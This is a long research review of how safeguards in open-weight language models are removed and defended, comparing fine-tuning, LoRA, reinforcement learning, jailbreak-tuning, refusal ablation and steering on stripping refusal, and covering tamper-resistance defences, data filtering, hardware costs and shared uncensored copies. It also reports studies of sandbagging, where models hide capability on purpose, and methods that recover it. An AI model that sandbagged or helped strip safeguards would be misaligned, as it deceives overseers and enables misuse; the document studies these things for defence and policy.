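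### Nine kinds of tampering on 21 models

The broadest comparison of training methods is TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of them had extra protection against tampering. Eight of the nine kinds of tampering involved training:

- Two trained the model on harmless text from books, one by full fine-tuning and one by LoRA, to represent a developer who weakens a safeguard by accident.
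- Two trained it on harmful requests with compliant answers, again by full fine-tuning and by LoRA.
- One used harmful examples in French.
- Three were forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds the kind of wording found in jailbreak prompts to the harmful examples.

The ninth, an embedding attack, did not change the model's weights. It searched for an input that would elicit a harmful reply, using numbers that no typed text would produce.

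For each combination of model and training method, the team tried 40 configurations. They kept the one that produced the most harmful replies without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. For example, a model that originally scored 50% had to score at least 45% after training. This limit excludes badly damaged models, such as a version of Qwen3 8B whose score fell from 59% to 18% after full fine-tuning.

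The harmfulness score came from the StrongREJECT rubric. It runs from 0 to 1 and takes into account whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its reply was. The averages across models were:

| Tampering | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, most effective form | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.82 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, second form | 0.79 |
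| Jailbreak-tuning, third form | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning in French | 0.76 |

Full fine-tuning outperformed LoRA by only 0.01, so LoRA, which takes less compute, seems about as good for removing refusal. Every model had a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. In a smaller follow-up test, larger models were no safer. After LoRA training on harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Training on harmless book text had a weaker effect but still raised harmfulness.

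Some differences between models reflect capability more than willingness. Under malicious tampering, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.76 on average and the 8B version 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The small model's replies were less specific and less convincing. The rubric doesn't check answers against a key, so a convincing reply can score well and still be wrong.

The embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. However, each run cost seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning run, so the team used one configuration from earlier research without searching for a better one. The training methods had 40 attempts per model, and only the best result counted. The comparison therefore does not show that changes at run time are generally weaker than training.

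Unlike refusal ablation, the embedding attack needs a new search for each request. The nine kinds of tampering did not include refusal ablation, expert masking or decoding changes, so the results don't show how those methods rank. When Dombrowski and colleagues compared ablation with fine-tuning directly, the ablated models complied more often.

TamperBench also can't show how much capability training adds. Its search rewarded harmful replies and used MMLU-Pro only to limit the loss of general ability, so it would not have ranked a configuration higher for teaching a model a lot of chemistry.

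### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous someone else could make it after release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

They assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good software for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could not have built a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on this one. Apart from a company that can build its own model, such an attacker is about as far from a non-expert as possible.

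The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, using a mix of public and specially made biology tasks. They compared this model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

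| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better, even before the extra training |
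| Average of four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over the other open-weight models, because the team did not give those models the same training. The team instead used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get past their refusals, and gave DeepSeek R1 a browsing tool in some of the tests.

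The effect of removing refusal is clearest on the test with long written answers. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version exceeded the experts' score of roughly 20%. Compliance (C) rose from zero to nearly one, which would have greatly increased effective dangerous capability even if accuracy (A) had not changed.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. The released model could already use a browsing tool, so a user could attach one without any training. The specialist training therefore seems to account for only part of the total gain. Even after extra training on finding errors in lab procedures, the model stayed below the expert baseline.

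The team also looked for signs that gpt-oss lacked biological knowledge that an attacker could restore. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the model's biology pretraining datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that more pretraining on biology might not bring quick gains, but they did not test this.

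Cybersecurity is a better test of training for skill because the original model never refused these tasks. The team trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on these rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and o3 still did at least as well. In five simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

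Most failures came from poor general habits. The model misjudged how long commands would take, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. It never tried to use the browser in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The team also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several next steps, but no method added more than four points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each.

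These small gains do not show that training for skill is generally ineffective. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements at most. They also note that their specialist datasets were fairly small and their tools simple, so another team might get more out of the same model. A less thoroughly trained model has more room to improve, like the Qwen models that reinforcement learning improved greatly in Karan and Du's mathematics tests.

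OpenAI cited the results among its reasons for releasing the model, but the comparison with other models quickly became outdated. By 2026, Hossain and colleagues estimated that leading open-weight models were only several months behind closed ones. OpenAI had already treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological capability in July 2025, meaning that it might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The best open-weight models of late 2026 have therefore probably passed both ChatGPT Agent and o3 in general ability, even without fine-tuning. The finding that a fine-tuned gpt-oss remained below o3 doesn't apply to these newer models, although much of the gain from fine-tuning them may still come from removing refusal, at least if they were trained as thoroughly as gpt-oss.

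### Recovering capabilities that a model hides

Experiments on "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it can, allow a more direct comparison of training with other methods. Researchers can create such a model by training it to give weak answers unless the prompt contains a password. The password reveals how much capability is hidden, so they can calculate how much of it another method recovers:

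recovery = (score after the intervention − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 25% when locked, 75% with the password and 70% after some intervention, that intervention has recovered 90% of the hidden capability. People are unlikely to download a locked model, but these models are useful here because we know how much capability is hidden, which we almost never do otherwise.

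*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully recover a locked capability. Training that unlocked one capability could also unlock others, even those with different passwords.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and two partners built two sandbagging models from Llama 3.3 70B and gave them, mixed with three honest models, to a separate team of investigators. Prompting misled the investigators because it improved some honest models more than it improved one of the sandbagging models. Training on a single correct solution to a task, repeated many times, recovered all the hidden capability on that task.

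Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals to nearly zero but recovered none of the lost performance. A model can therefore underperform for reasons unrelated to refusal, and removing refusal may not fix them.

The experiment also shows why a gain after training is hard to interpret. On a set of security challenges, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, but training on one solution raised it by about 35, and the additional 22 or so can't have come from the hidden skill that the password unlocked. Training also raised an honest model's score on science questions by ten points. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. A higher score after training can therefore come from hidden skill being released, better ordinary performance or a trick that works only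 on the test.

Early attempts to recover hidden capability by steering did poorly. According to a later study that challenges the result, *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark, found that fine-tuning worked but adding a steering vector failed. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), steering recovered hidden capability only partially at best, and a short addition to the prompt worked better.

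The later study, by Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, attributes the failure to the form of steering. Instead of adding a vector or projecting a direction out, Le and colleagues set the activation's extent along the direction to the value t that it has when the model answers honestly:

h' = h − r(r·h) + tr

In the earlier invented example, the activation (4, 7) extends 8 units along r = (0.6, 0.8). If honest answers extend 2 units, the operation removes 8 units and adds back 2, which gives (0.4, 2.2).

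The distinction matters because the lock opens only when the activation passes a threshold. In one small Qwen model, the activation was −28 on the chosen scale when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the activation reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one. Projection sets the activation to 0, which is still on the locked side, and it recovered only 26% of the hidden capability. In another model, whose unlocked value was close to zero, projection recovered 93%.

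On multiple-choice tests, setting the value directly recovered 94–101% in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, matching fine-tuning. On the same type of test, it recovered 94% and 99% in two of the locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third. It also recovered hidden programming ability in three specialised coding models, but was less reliable in a general one. It failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose training disrupts their activations again after each edit.

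Le and colleagues obtained the honest values by running the locked models with the password, which an outsider might not have. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging examples were enough, but someone still has to obtain the honest ones. Fine-tuning needs correct answers instead, and these can come from any source.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting with training and with switching off selected attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens. The prompting methods were worked examples and a fixed opening for the reply. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and each of the last three columns shows the better of two versions.

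| Model | How it came to underperform | Prompting | Prompting with heads switched off | Full fine-tuning or LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | Instructions | 31 | 37 | 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | Instructions | 73 | 77 | 64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instructions | 51 | 59 | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instructions | 28 | 47 | 74 |
| Mistral, base | Password lock | 58 | 58 | 39 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Password lock | 51 | 53 | 21 |
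| Mistral, base | Circuit-breaking | 61 | 61 | 58 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Circuit-breaking | 28 | 28 | 34 |

(The Llama figure is for LoRA only.)

Fine-tuning worked best on three of the four models instructed to underperform, but it did badly on the password-locked ones, where prompting worked well. Taylor and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the teams trained the models and built the locks differently. Niyigaba and colleagues' results varied greatly between runs. Full fine-tuning of Qwen3 32B, for example, averaged 64% with a standard deviation of 19 points. Taylor and colleagues kept the stage of training that improved the score most. A small dataset can be enough for someone who knows how to train and can check the results, but others may fail with the same method.

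Training only a small add-on for the selected heads gave much steadier results, averaging 70% with a standard deviation of one point on Qwen3 32B. It also raised the two password-locked models to about 52%, so knowing where to intervene helped training as well as prompting.

These experiments give little reason to think that editing activations can unlock dangerous capabilities that competent fine-tuning cannot. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone who can make such edits has access to the weights and can therefore use fine-tuning, which already recovers hidden capability. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that had come to hide its abilities for its own reasons, so fine-tuning might also work less well on a real case of sandbagging.

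### How the interventions compare

The table below combines these results with those on steering, experts and decoding. The ratings are rough judgements, because no study has tested all the interventions on the same models. An asterisk marks weak or indirect evidence, and a question mark means no direct evidence. "Skill" is the skill needed to make the change, since using a finished copy takes much less.

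| Intervention | Gain in willingness | Gain in capability | Loss of quality | Skill | Ease of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding change | Small | Large where answers are easy to check, often small elsewhere | Small* | Low for common settings | Easy, as settings |
| Steering with a fixed vector, other than for refusal | Depends on the direction* | Little or none | Small to large, depending on strength | High* | Small file, but needs special software |
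| Refusal ablation | Very large in ordinary chat models | Little or none | Small in short answers, larger in long reasoning* | Medium* | Easy, as a modified copy |
| Expert masking | Moderate* | ? | ? | High* | Possible as a modified copy* |
| Re-routing between experts | ? | Usually small | Small* | High* | Needs special software |
| LoRA | Very large | Good at recovering hidden skills; new knowledge depends on the data* | Small to large | Medium to high* | Easy, as an add-on or a modified copy |
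| Full fine-tuning | Very large | Much the same as LoRA, perhaps with more room for new knowledge* | Small to severe | High* | Easy, as a modified copy |
| Reinforcement learning | Very large* | Large in some base models, small in gpt-oss beyond removing refusal and adding browsing | Small* | Very high | Easy, as a modified copy |

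## Which built-in safeguards withstand which changes

Most of the models in these comparisons had ordinary refusal training, which developers never meant to withstand tampering. A developer who plans to publish weights can try to make refusal harder to remove, or can keep hazardous knowledge out of the model so that removing refusal gains little.

### Protecting refusal

The best-known defence trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it under the name TAR. At each step, the training software copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and measures how strongly the copy now prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. Training minimises

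harm after simulated fine-tuning + λ × damage to ordinary performance

where λ sets how much the developer cares about keeping the model useful. The definition of harm matters a good deal. An earlier method simply rewarded a model for making the simulated attacker's training go badly. Models learned to make it go very badly for the first few steps, after which it worked as usual.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examines several defences, including SEAM, which is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. SEAM trains the model until the weight changes that help with harmful examples point the opposite way from those that help with ordinary tasks. If the defence works, someone who trains the model to comply with harmful requests ends up with a model that does everything badly.

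Other defences are designed to withstand refusal ablation, and Young reviews several. One removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it, which cut the success of ablation on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. Another trains the model on longer refusals, so that refusal depends on many tokens. Ablation then lowered refusal by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in unprotected models. A third removes the direction at random during training so that the model learns to rebuild refusal without it, which reduced successful attacks by about 95%.

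These figures come from the papers that proposed the defences, and such figures have often proved too optimistic. Casper and colleagues (2025) noted that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while independent testers usually break the best defences within several hundred training steps. One protected model in TamperBench had learned to refuse under simulated ablation, but it still became highly compliant under at least one other kind of tampering.

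Protection against fine-tuning doesn't carry over to ablation either. Kuo and colleagues found that defences built against fine-tuning can fail against methods that take less compute and involve no training. This may be because TAR prepares a model for small changes made by training, and SEAM's trap works only if someone trains the model. Neither defence removes the harmful knowledge, so someone who suppresses refusal without training can still reach it.

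When Kuo and colleagues added simulated ablation to the training objective, the success rate of no-training methods fell by 10–20 percentage points, according to the paper's summary, and by more in some tests. Combining this objective with TAR gave some protection against both ablation and fine-tuning. No combination made a tampered model refuse as reliably as an untouched one.

This is the closest any evidence comes to showing that no-training methods can defeat a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning. But Hossain and colleagues also defeated TAR and six other defences with fine-tuning. A skilled person could therefore probably use training to expose any danger that no-training methods expose. Still, because these methods exist, a developer who tests a defence only against fine-tuning may think it much stronger than it is.

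### What protection costs

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences separately to each of three models with 8 billion parameters, then tampered with all 21 protected models. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, as in their other tests.

Four of the defences made almost no difference. On two of the three models, average harmfulness after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of its level without protection. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. The remaining two defences badly damaged the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. That is about what guessing would achieve, since most questions in the test have ten options. Even so, average harmfulness after tampering was at least 0.70.

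A protected model published by TAR's developers did somewhat better, with a worst harmfulness score 0.12 below that of the unprotected model. But it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 without protection. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of this loss, and wrong answers for the rest. Kuo and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained their own version of TAR, which lowered the score on the easier MMLU test from 68.0% to 47.4%. SEAM lowered the score by five points. Kuo and colleagues' ablation defence had a different side effect in one small model, which went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them.

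Few developers would accept losses as large as TAR's in a model they want people to use. Part of the apparent resistance may also just reflect those losses, since a model that has lost a lot of knowledge gives worse answers to harmful questions too.

The defences did better against a weaker attack that used few training steps and only a small share of harmful examples. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences for this attack, one of them lowered the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuned defences failed against full-strength fine-tuning, where harmfulness was at least 0.82 every time. The defences might still help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing a few bad examples among them.

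### Removing the knowledge

Developers can limit a model's hazardous knowledge by filtering the training data before pretraining or by unlearning afterwards. A common unlearning method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector and keeps its activations on other text as they were.

In the Deep Ignorance study, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version passed suspect documents to a small classifier so that harmless ones could stay. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

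A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test of hazardous biology, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and their general ability had not suffered.

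The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not increase their hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit-breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own activations on hazardous subjects.

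Later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The word-level models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in other sciences stayed about the same.

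The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned from the remaining text, not how hard it would be to teach the model medicine afterwards. To measure that difficulty, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The word-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

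Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made models actively worse at medicine during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, but every 50 steps they ran one training step in reverse on some of those documents to make the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how many million medical tokens each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Words filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with reverse training |
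|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Reverse training raised the requirement about twentyfold in the largest model, with little loss of general ability. Word-level filtering did much worse here than in Rathi and Radford's earlier study. Their figures imply it was nearly nine times as resistant as document filtering, but in the table its advantage is never much more than twofold. The two teams used different model sizes and removed different shares of the data, which may explain part of the gap.

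Even the best result in the table, two million tokens, is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance study, though the tests aren't equivalent. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models well past the point where the models caught up, and the reverse-trained versions were still worse at medical questions than the versions with filtering alone.

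### What it costs to put knowledge back

The computing is cheap in every case. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data and the necessary skill could reverse the Deep Ignorance filtering for less than $100. Their experiments used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, with computing costs of about $80 for the largest model. Recovery cost more for larger models, but not enough to stop anyone with the necessary data and skill.

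O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real obstacle. Li and colleagues, who created the hazardous-biology test and the fine-tuning texts, say their datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, even though the material is fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material might take more money and expertise. But nobody has established how good the data would need to be, and Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether tamper resistance can be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

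Filtering works better against harms that depend on precise facts found in a small part of the training data. It has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text or attempting to comply with harmful requests, neither of which requires special knowledge. Filtering is also difficult for cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same material.

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that steers unwanted knowledge into a set of parameters the developer can later delete, much like the removable experts in REX. This method worked better than filtering when training text was mislabeled.

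In practice, filtering can be much less ambitious. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for adult content and personal data, and leaves filtering for individual harms to future training runs.

### Why steering cannot supply what a model never learned

Unlearning and filtering can produce similar test scores, but they respond differently to changes in activations. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering brought back some of what models had supposedly forgotten, and concludes that unlearning may suppress knowledge more than remove it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) also recovered unlearned answers, by inserting activations from the original model. Those activations may have supplied the knowledge, so this recovery doesn't prove that the unlearned model had kept it. A direction computed only from the unlearned model partly restored the answers,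 so the model had kept some of the knowledge but perhaps not all of it.

A model whose training data was filtered to exclude a subject lacks the knowledge to answer questions about it. Refusal ablation can only expose what a model already knows, and a fixed steering vector cannot supply the thousands of separate facts that make up a subject. If a model had never read about locks, removing refusal would make it willing to answer questions about them, but it would have to make up the details. For example, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which had no particular training to refuse medical questions, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

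O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to activations that would make their models, trained on filtered data, answer correctly. The search worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models could not see the options, so the changes had probably made them better at guessing. However, no filter is perfect, and a capable model might work out some missing facts from general science, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question.

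A document in the prompt can give a model knowledge it lacks, without any tampering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard alone but trivial with the summary of a certain scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit-breaking prevented this, but neither it nor any combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a relevant document.

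O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the document could also read it without the model. This is a fair reply when the answer is in one short passage, but it is weaker when somebody needs help understanding a difficult paper or combining several. Human experts search the web for technical answers more effectively than non-experts, and the same may be true of models. As of 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

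### Do newer models resist better?

Young compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Refusal was not uniformly harder to remove from the newer models, so the comparison does not show that developers are consistently getting better at protecting it. After removal attempts with one group of methods, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. With another method, they kept between 26 points less and 34 points more. The increase was clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs in only one pair.

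Each attempt had a fixed search budget, so a more persistent person might have removed more. Even so, the results give developers no reason to assume that newer models are safer from tampering. Outsiders also have little other evidence. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release.

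### Which safeguards raise the cost for non-experts

Defences that protect refusal make a model harder to alter. Non-experts can download a copy that someone else has already altered, so these defences stop them only if they stop everyone who might alter the model and share it. Present defences are far from achieving that, though the results against the weaker attack suggest they may stop a beginner who tries a standard method and gives up.

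If someone removes refusal from a model whose training data was filtered and publishes the result, everyone who downloads that copy gets a model that no longer refuses but still lacks the filtered information. Restoring the information requires finding suitable data, training the model and checking that its answers are right, all of which non-experts are poorly equipped to do. The protection lasts until one skilled person does this and shares the result. Non-experts can also give the model documents containing the missing information, but they have to know which documents to look for and which to trust.

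Another defence in Young's review trains the model to give mostly false answers to hazardous requests once its refusal is removed, rather than trying to preserve refusal. An expert might notice the errors and look elsewhere. A non-expert would find them much harder to spot, but so would a student or safety researcher with an innocent reason to ask.

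## Who can modify a model, who can run one and who only needs a copy

What a person can do with an open-weight model depends on their own skill and hardware, and on which altered copies other people have published or will run for them.

### Four kinds of actor

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people who might use a leading open-weight model. Ordinary users run the model with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can edit or fine-tune a model on a single server. Professional teams have enough engineers to fully fine-tune a model and to build agents, systems that let a model carry out long tasks with software tools. Well-resourced actors have expertise, money, computing power and private data comparable to those of a model's developer.

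Tse and colleagues don't assign every intervention to a tier. The table does so roughly, using their descriptions and the skill each change needs.

| Actor | Changes within reach | What stops the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Prompting, common decoding settings and, since late 2025, refusal ablation of smaller models | Steering, masking and training need code or data, and someone able to check the result |
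| Skilled developer | Also steering, expert masking, LoRA and full fine-tuning of small models | Too little memory for the largest models, too little specialist data, no environment for reinforcement learning |
| Professional team | Also full fine-tuning of larger models and some reinforcement learning | The cost of training the largest models, and a lack of private data |
| Well-resourced actor | All of them | Mainly the difficulty of finding data on subjects the developer filtered out |

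The non-expert considered here is an ordinary user. The attacker in Wallace and colleagues' worst-case test belongs in the bottom row.

Refusal ablation is a recent addition to the top row. Tse and colleagues describe ordinary users as people who don't modify weights, which was a fair description until about a year ago. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security company 10a Labs, removing refusal used to require a working knowledge of a model's internals. In November 2025 people began to use a free tool that automates the work. Financial Times reporters used it to remove refusal from one of Meta's models in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). They ran their tests with an AI safety group, so they may have had more help than most people would. Even so, the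 expectation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users will lack the skill to remove safeguards looks weaker than it did in February. The tool doesn't affect the other half of that expectation, that many will lack the incentive.

### The memory needed to run a model and to train one

Hardware is the other constraint. The memory that a model's weights occupy is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

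Many developers publish weights with 16 bits per parameter. Quantization can reduce this to 4, usually with a modest loss of quality. The last column of the table gives the memory needed for full fine-tuning, assuming a common setup that uses 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the adjustment to it, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the training.

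| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 16 bits | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 16 GB | 128 GB |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | 240 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 2 TB | 16 TB |
| 2.8 trillion (Moonshot's Kimi K3) | 1.4 TB | 5.6 TB | 45 TB |

On these assumptions, fully fine-tuning a model takes 32 times as much memory as its compressed weights. Low-rank adaptation needs much less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on instead. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an add-on with 1% as many parameters has 80 million. At 16 bytes each, these take 1.3 GB, on top of the 4 GB for the compressed model. Training also needs some working memory, which grows with the length of the examples. Refusal ablation needs little more memory than running the model.

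No-training interventions therefore need much less hardware than full fine-tuning, but only slightly less than LoRA. Many people whose computers can run a small model could also train a LoRA add-on for it, if they knew how and had suitable data. They can also rent a larger machine. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), a study of modified models, cites an experiment in which a team used LoRA to remove most of a 70-billion-parameter model's safeguards for less than $200.

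Running a model takes somewhat more memory than its weights do. The research group Epoch AI made a fuller calculation in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025):

memory to run = weights + record of the text so far + overhead

With the record, the model doesn't have to recalculate every earlier token each time it adds a new one. For a typical model working with 8,000 tokens of text, Epoch AI allowed about 7 GB for the record and 2 GB for overhead. With those allowances, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory can hold a 4-bit model of about 27 billion parameters, and a 32 GB card, which cost less than $2,500, can hold one of about 40 billion.

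Long reasoning tightens these limits. With 20,000 tokens of text, the record grows to about 16 GB, and by the same arithmetic the larger card has room for only about 25 billion parameters. A person with a home computer may therefore have to choose between a larger model and one that reasons for longer.

Someone willing to wait can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower. A laptop with 128 GB of memory can hold a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, but not a trillion-parameter model, even at 2 bits. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 44 gaming cards with 32 GB each. A mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed.

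### How far models on home computers trail the best

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 7 months on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

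That estimate is more than a year old, and newer ones mostly concern open-weight models too large for a home computer. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute tested two open-weight models and warned that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

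*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis based on 17 tests, is less favorable to open-weight models. It puts their lag at 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag a user would notice. The analysis also found that the gap had been growing since January 2025. AISI found it narrowing, but only looked at cybersecurity, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

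Models that fit a home computer can't be ahead of the best open-weight models, so they presumably trail by at least as much as these figures. They have nevertheless improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open-weight models that could run on a top-priced laptop with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026 the best score on one general index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's memory stayed the same. (This doesn't mean the newer model is 4.7 times as capable, because the index has no such scale.)

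A lag of several months gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't keep a capability out of reach for long. Although Kimi K3 is too large to run at home by the arithmetic above, a smaller model that does the same things may run there a year or two later.

### One person alters a model and many download it

Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between their four tiers matters more than any single tier. A professional team or well-resourced actor can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run.

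In practice, the suppliers are often much less formidable. 10a Labs searched the largest model-hosting site for copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found at least 1,055 accounts that had altered models to remove safeguards. 61% of them had published only one such model. A second group, of at least 1,011 accounts, repackages other people's altered models, mostly by compressing them into formats that run on home computers. Only 24% of the accounts that altered models also repackage. Some repackagers take requests, so a person can ask for a version that fits a particular laptop.

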